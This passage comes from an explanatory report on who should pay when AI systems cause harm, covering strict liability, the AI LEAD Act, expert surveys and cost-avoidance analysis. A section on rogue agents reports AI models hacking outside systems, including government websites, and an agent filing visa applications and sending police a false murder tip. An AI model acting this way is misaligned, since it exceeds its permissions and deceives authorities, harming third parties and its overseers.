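The centrist group Renew also rejected the old proposal in committee. In November 2026 it invited Megan Garcia to speak at the Parliament. In *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), Renew Europe notes that the Commission promised to assess whether a new proposal is needed, and wants that assessment to consider how easily families can obtain redress. The new Directive covers death and psychological injury, so a European family in Garcia's position could already use it, but they would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, not merely that its words were harmful.

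## Proposals on who should pay for harm

The European Directive leaves out many kinds of harm, and American courts have only begun to apply injury law to AI models. Scholars and legislators have made different proposals about who should pay. Some proposals would make the developer pay no matter how careful it was, some would make whoever chose the harmful use pay, and others would divide responsibility among the companies involved.

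### Strict liability for developers

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for harm their systems cause. Most American injury claims depend on negligence, so the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil thinks this will often be impossible with advanced AI, because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe. A developer could take every known precaution, release a dangerous model anyway and owe nothing. Weil proposes that courts treat training and releasing highly unpredictable systems as abnormally dangerous, as they already do blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they weren't negligent, which would give them a reason to consider whether to release a model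 at all.

*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts someone, whatever the owner did to prevent it. At a hearing in September 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

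Weil also wants extra, punitive damages after some smaller accidents, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that bankrupts it. Suppose one kind of failure usually causes €10 million of harm, but one time in 1,000 it causes €100 billion, far more than the developer owns. The rare disaster adds about €100 million to the average cost of a failure. A developer that expects to pay only €10 million will spend too little on prevention. Under Weil's proposal, a court could add roughly €100 million to the damages in an ordinary case, while the developer can still pay. But the court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

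### Liability for whoever chose the use

Many defenders of open-weight models would make whoever uses a model harmfully pay for the harm. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others had modified. The computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed the bill and compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Ng wanted the law to regulate applications instead. The governor vetoed the bill.

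Ng's argument fits the culture ministry well. The ministry decides to suppress news of the strike, and the developer has no say. Making the ministry pay also leaves the exiles' newspaper free to use the same weights. The comparison with motors is weaker for a hosted model, because a developer can train the model to refuse some requests and can cut off a customer, whereas a motor works for anyone who uses it. Motor makers also have to pay when the motor is faulty. And whoever chose how to use the model may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

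The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, applies a similar idea to licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. It would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools, but the shield would not cover an app that teenagers use at home. PYMNTS reports that a developer could claim this protection only if it published the model's key design specifications and a model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. The bill would also stop states from making their own liability rules for professionals' use of these tools. Professionals are a reasonable group to start with because they have training, duties to their clients and usually insurance.

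### Dividing responsibility among several companies

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing duties between developers, fine-tuners, the companies that build models into products, and deployers:

- control, meaning who decides how the relevant part of the system works;
- foreseeability, meaning who could reasonably have expected the harm;
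- benefit, meaning who gains from the system;
- capability, meaning who has the skill, resources and access to prevent the harm.

A bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend some of the savings on training its staff and monitoring the results. The developer should test the underlying model for bias, because it has expertise and access that most banks lack. If it is unclear whether a developer or a fine-tuner should fix a fault, Teichmann would ask who controls that aspect of the model and can fix it.

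The principles point fairly clearly to the clinic chain that told its health adviser to stop recommending doctors. The chain controlled the new instruction, could foresee missed emergencies and benefited from fewer appointments. The builder had some capability to prevent the change, since it could have locked the safety instruction. The principles conflict more for the developer of an open-weight model, which may have been the company best able to test the model but has no control over downloaded copies. Teichmann does not rank the principles, so a court would still have to choose between them.

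Teichmann accepts lighter duties for open-weight developers because they have given up control. But they chose to give it up, and a developer should not escape responsibility for a known danger by publishing the weights. The article is mainly about regulatory duties, not damages, and its discussion of compensation relies partly on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had already decided to withdraw.

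In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler, voluntary rule. They say an organisation should take on a safety task if it has enough information and capability to do it, or substantially more than others in the supply chain.

Any division of responsibility can leave the injured person with nobody to blame. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk may come from how several companies' technologies interact, and may appear only once somebody uses the finished system. Suppose a developer trains a model to put warnings at the end of its answers, a builder cuts every answer to 100 words to fit a phone screen, and a clinic asks for detailed advice. Each choice is defensible, but together they remove the warning. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated organisation that uses the system primarily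 responsible, but also hold the others to account for what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. Joint liability for damages, like that in the European Directive, would reduce the problem.

### What 272 experts thought

A large survey suggests that specialists expect developers to do most of the work of preventing harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, such as discrimination, fraud and cyberattacks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

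For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models and the group made up of governments, regulators and standards bodies each had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly had medians of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Many experts reasoned that prevention works best at the developer level because a developer's decisions affect everything built on its model.

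Saeri and colleagues argue that spreading responsibility across more companies can add layers of protection, but can also create an "accountability sink", in which everyone shares responsibility and nobody acts on it. They would keep the main responsibility with developers and governments.

These ratings are weak evidence of who should pay damages. The experts rated responsibility for addressing a risk, and the study defined responsibility as a combination of the obligation to act, the capability to act and causal influence on the harm. A rating of 5 could reflect any of these. Governments scored as high as developers, but few people would conclude that governments should pay as much as developers when a chatbot injures someone.

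Some of the experts in the sample nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and people who specialise in AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people assessing each risk ranged from 34 to 163. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the data or the analysis. Banks use a lot of AI and would gain if developers carried more responsibility. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle.

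### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose a thousand deployers use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing €2 million of harm. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × €2 million, or €20 million a year. The developer could spend €5 million on a filter that halves the risk. Or each deployer could cut the risk by 70% by spending €8,000 on checks suited to its own work, such as having an employee review risky answers.

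| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's filter | €5 million | €10 million | €5 million |
| Checks by all 1,000 deployers | €8 million | €14 million | €6 million |
| Checks by only 500 deployers | €4 million | €7 million | €3 million |
| Filter and checks by all 1,000 deployers | €13 million | €17 million | €4 million |

If every deployer can pay damages, the law should make them liable for harm. Each would then spend €8,000 on checks that reduce its expected damages from €20,000 to €6,000, and the gain from these checks would be €1 million more than the gain from the filter.

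A deployer that could never pay damages has no such reason to spend money on the checks. Each deployer that skips them reduces the gain by €6,000, so the filter becomes the better choice once 167 of the thousand do so. If half the deployers are unable to pay and skip the checks, the gain falls to €3 million.

Using both precautions is worse than using either one fully. Once the filter has halved the risk, the checks prevent only another €7 million of harm but still cost €8 million. This assumes the checks remove the same share of the risk with the filter as without it, which may be wrong if the two catch different mistakes.

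The law can also make one company pay for all the harm and let it find the cheapest precaution. If that company is a developer that hosts the model, it can require deployers to do the checks and suspend those that don't. Even deployers without money would then have to check. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do this, and its filter is less reliable because users can remove it. If 200 of the thousand deployers removed the filter, its net gain would fall from €5 million to €3 million, the same as the net gain from checks by half the deployers.

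The answer depends heavily on the figures. A filter that cut the risk by 40% would gain €3 million, and one that cut it by 60% would gain €7 million, more than the checks would gain even if every deployer did them. Legislators rarely have figures that precise. They probably know more about which companies can pay, and in this example that matters as much as the quality of the filter.

### Foresight, open models and insurance

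Developers object that they cannot foresee every use of a general model. Supporters of strict liability reply that an unpredictable product is more dangerous, so developers should be more cautious before releasing it. This reply works well for faults in the weights, which a developer can look for and which reach every customer, but less well for harm that depends on facts only the deployer knows, such as that the clinic chain's appointments were full.

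Strict liability could also discourage open release, because a developer that gives its model away earns no fees to cover its users' accidents and cannot supervise those users. Legislators could protect small open projects with an exemption like the European Directive's for non-commercial releases. Kahn lists the effect on open release as a possible drawback, along with the chance that strict liability might not work and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. For example, a developer that hosts its model and must pay for harm caused by a customer's hiring tool may prefer to sell its own, so that it can control the risk and keep the profit.

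Insurers may be unwilling to cover the developer. If the thousand deployers in the example each run a separate risk because of their own prompts, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and rarely more than twenty, so it can set a price. If the risk comes from a fault in the weights they all share, decades may pass without a claim, and then all thousand may claim at once, for a total of €2 billion. The average cost is €20 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve for the shared fault. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

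One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident up to a limit. A similar fund for AI would have to decide which developers belong in it, and a company in another country that publishes model weights for free might never contribute.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, the most detailed American bill, would make developers liable and set rules for when deployers pay. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley argues that parents should be able to sue an AI company just as they can sue the maker of a defective toy car.

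U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) classifies AI systems as products and gives an injured person four grounds for suing a developer:

- the developer designed the system carelessly;
- it gave inadequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

Only the last ground is strict liability. A person claiming careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill's definition of harm is much broader than the European Directive's and includes financial loss, damage to reputation and severe emotional distress. A job applicant who lost wages because of a badly designed hiring tool might therefore have a claim.

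A deployer is liable as a developer in two situations. The first is when it deliberately makes a change that alters the system's purpose, function or design, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A change that only reduces a risk does not count. The second is when it intentionally misuses the system, contrary to its intended use, and this causes the harm. Neither situation requires a change to the model's weights. The clinic chain would probably meet the first test, because its contract forbade the new instruction and the instruction changed what the adviser did for people with dangerous symptoms.

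If the developer has not stated an intended use, courts would infer one from its target market and how it distributes the system. A developer that sells an assistant for every kind of office work would therefore struggle to argue that a particular office use was misuse. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat vague marketing similarly.

The bill also lets a court hold a deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, as Character Technologies may be, or beyond the court's reach. An American company that ran DeepSeek R1 unchanged could therefore have to pay for R1's defects. It could then seek repayment from DeepSeek, but it would have the same difficulty suing DeepSeek as the injured person did. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, but people would still have the weights they had already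 downloaded. Making deployers liable for developers' defects would give American companies a strong reason to test foreign models carefully or avoid them.

If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that has neither modified nor misused the system. If both companies are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording is contradictory, because joint and several liability normally makes each company liable for the whole amount. It is therefore unclear whether the developer would owe everything or only its own share if the deployer were bankrupt.

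The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, sponsored by Durbin and Hawley, would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive the injured person's rights or unreasonably limit liability. According to the sponsors' summary, people would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could keep stronger protections. The Act would also apply to harm that happened before it passed. Developers could fairly object that they couldn't have predicted this when they set their prices and safeguards under the old rules.

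The libertarian magazine Reason argues in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors reply that it leaves companies free to decide how to develop their systems and holds them responsible for the results. A later Senate draft copies the rule on deployers and adds a duty of care for chatbots, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

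### Washington's response to rogue agents

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley announced a second bill on 29 September, and Roll Call reported on it after a Senate hearing the next day. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also apply criminal penalties for hacking to AI companies and to people who use an agent to commit crimes. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by 1 October.

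Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. A developer that never tested whether its agent could break into other computers might be careless without being reckless. The injured person would therefore have to prove more under the second bill than under the AI LEAD Act, although the second bill covers the user's conduct more directly. Ohm warned at the hearing that criminal law is also weak here, because hacking offences often require intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

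The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, consider existing law more effective, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", or face unspecified consequences.

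That warning followed a disclosure by Anthropic. According to Kahn, one of the company's internal research agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer, so nobody had to decide which of the two was responsible. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the think tank Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. Legal experts also told Eastland that existing laws may be too weak for the federal government to use against harm by AI agents.

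The administration's approach depends on state law more than its statements suggest, because states make most American injury law. Senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If it also overrode state liability rules, injured people could lose some of the claims that Bessent and Sacks rely on. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that the same bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that on 7 October the House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

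| Federal proposal | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Mainly the professional who used the tool, if the developer met the disclosure conditions | Introduced June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer; also a deployer that modifies or misuses the system, or stands in for an absent developer | In committee since September 2025 |
| Senate duty of care | Developers that neglect catastrophic risks, though the reports do not settle whether victims could sue | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
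| Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill | The developer for reckless design, the user for reckless deployment | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | The developer | Draft released October 2026 |

None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

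### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has already made a more modest change to its law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Dutch tax authority used a similar excuse when it said that no human had decided to discriminate.

AB 316 does not create strict liability or settle whether the developer or the deployer is liable. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or present evidence that another company was at fault. If the clinic chain were in California, it could not defend itself by saying the adviser acted on its own. It could still blame the builder for leaving the safety instruction editable, and the builder could show the court who edited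 it.
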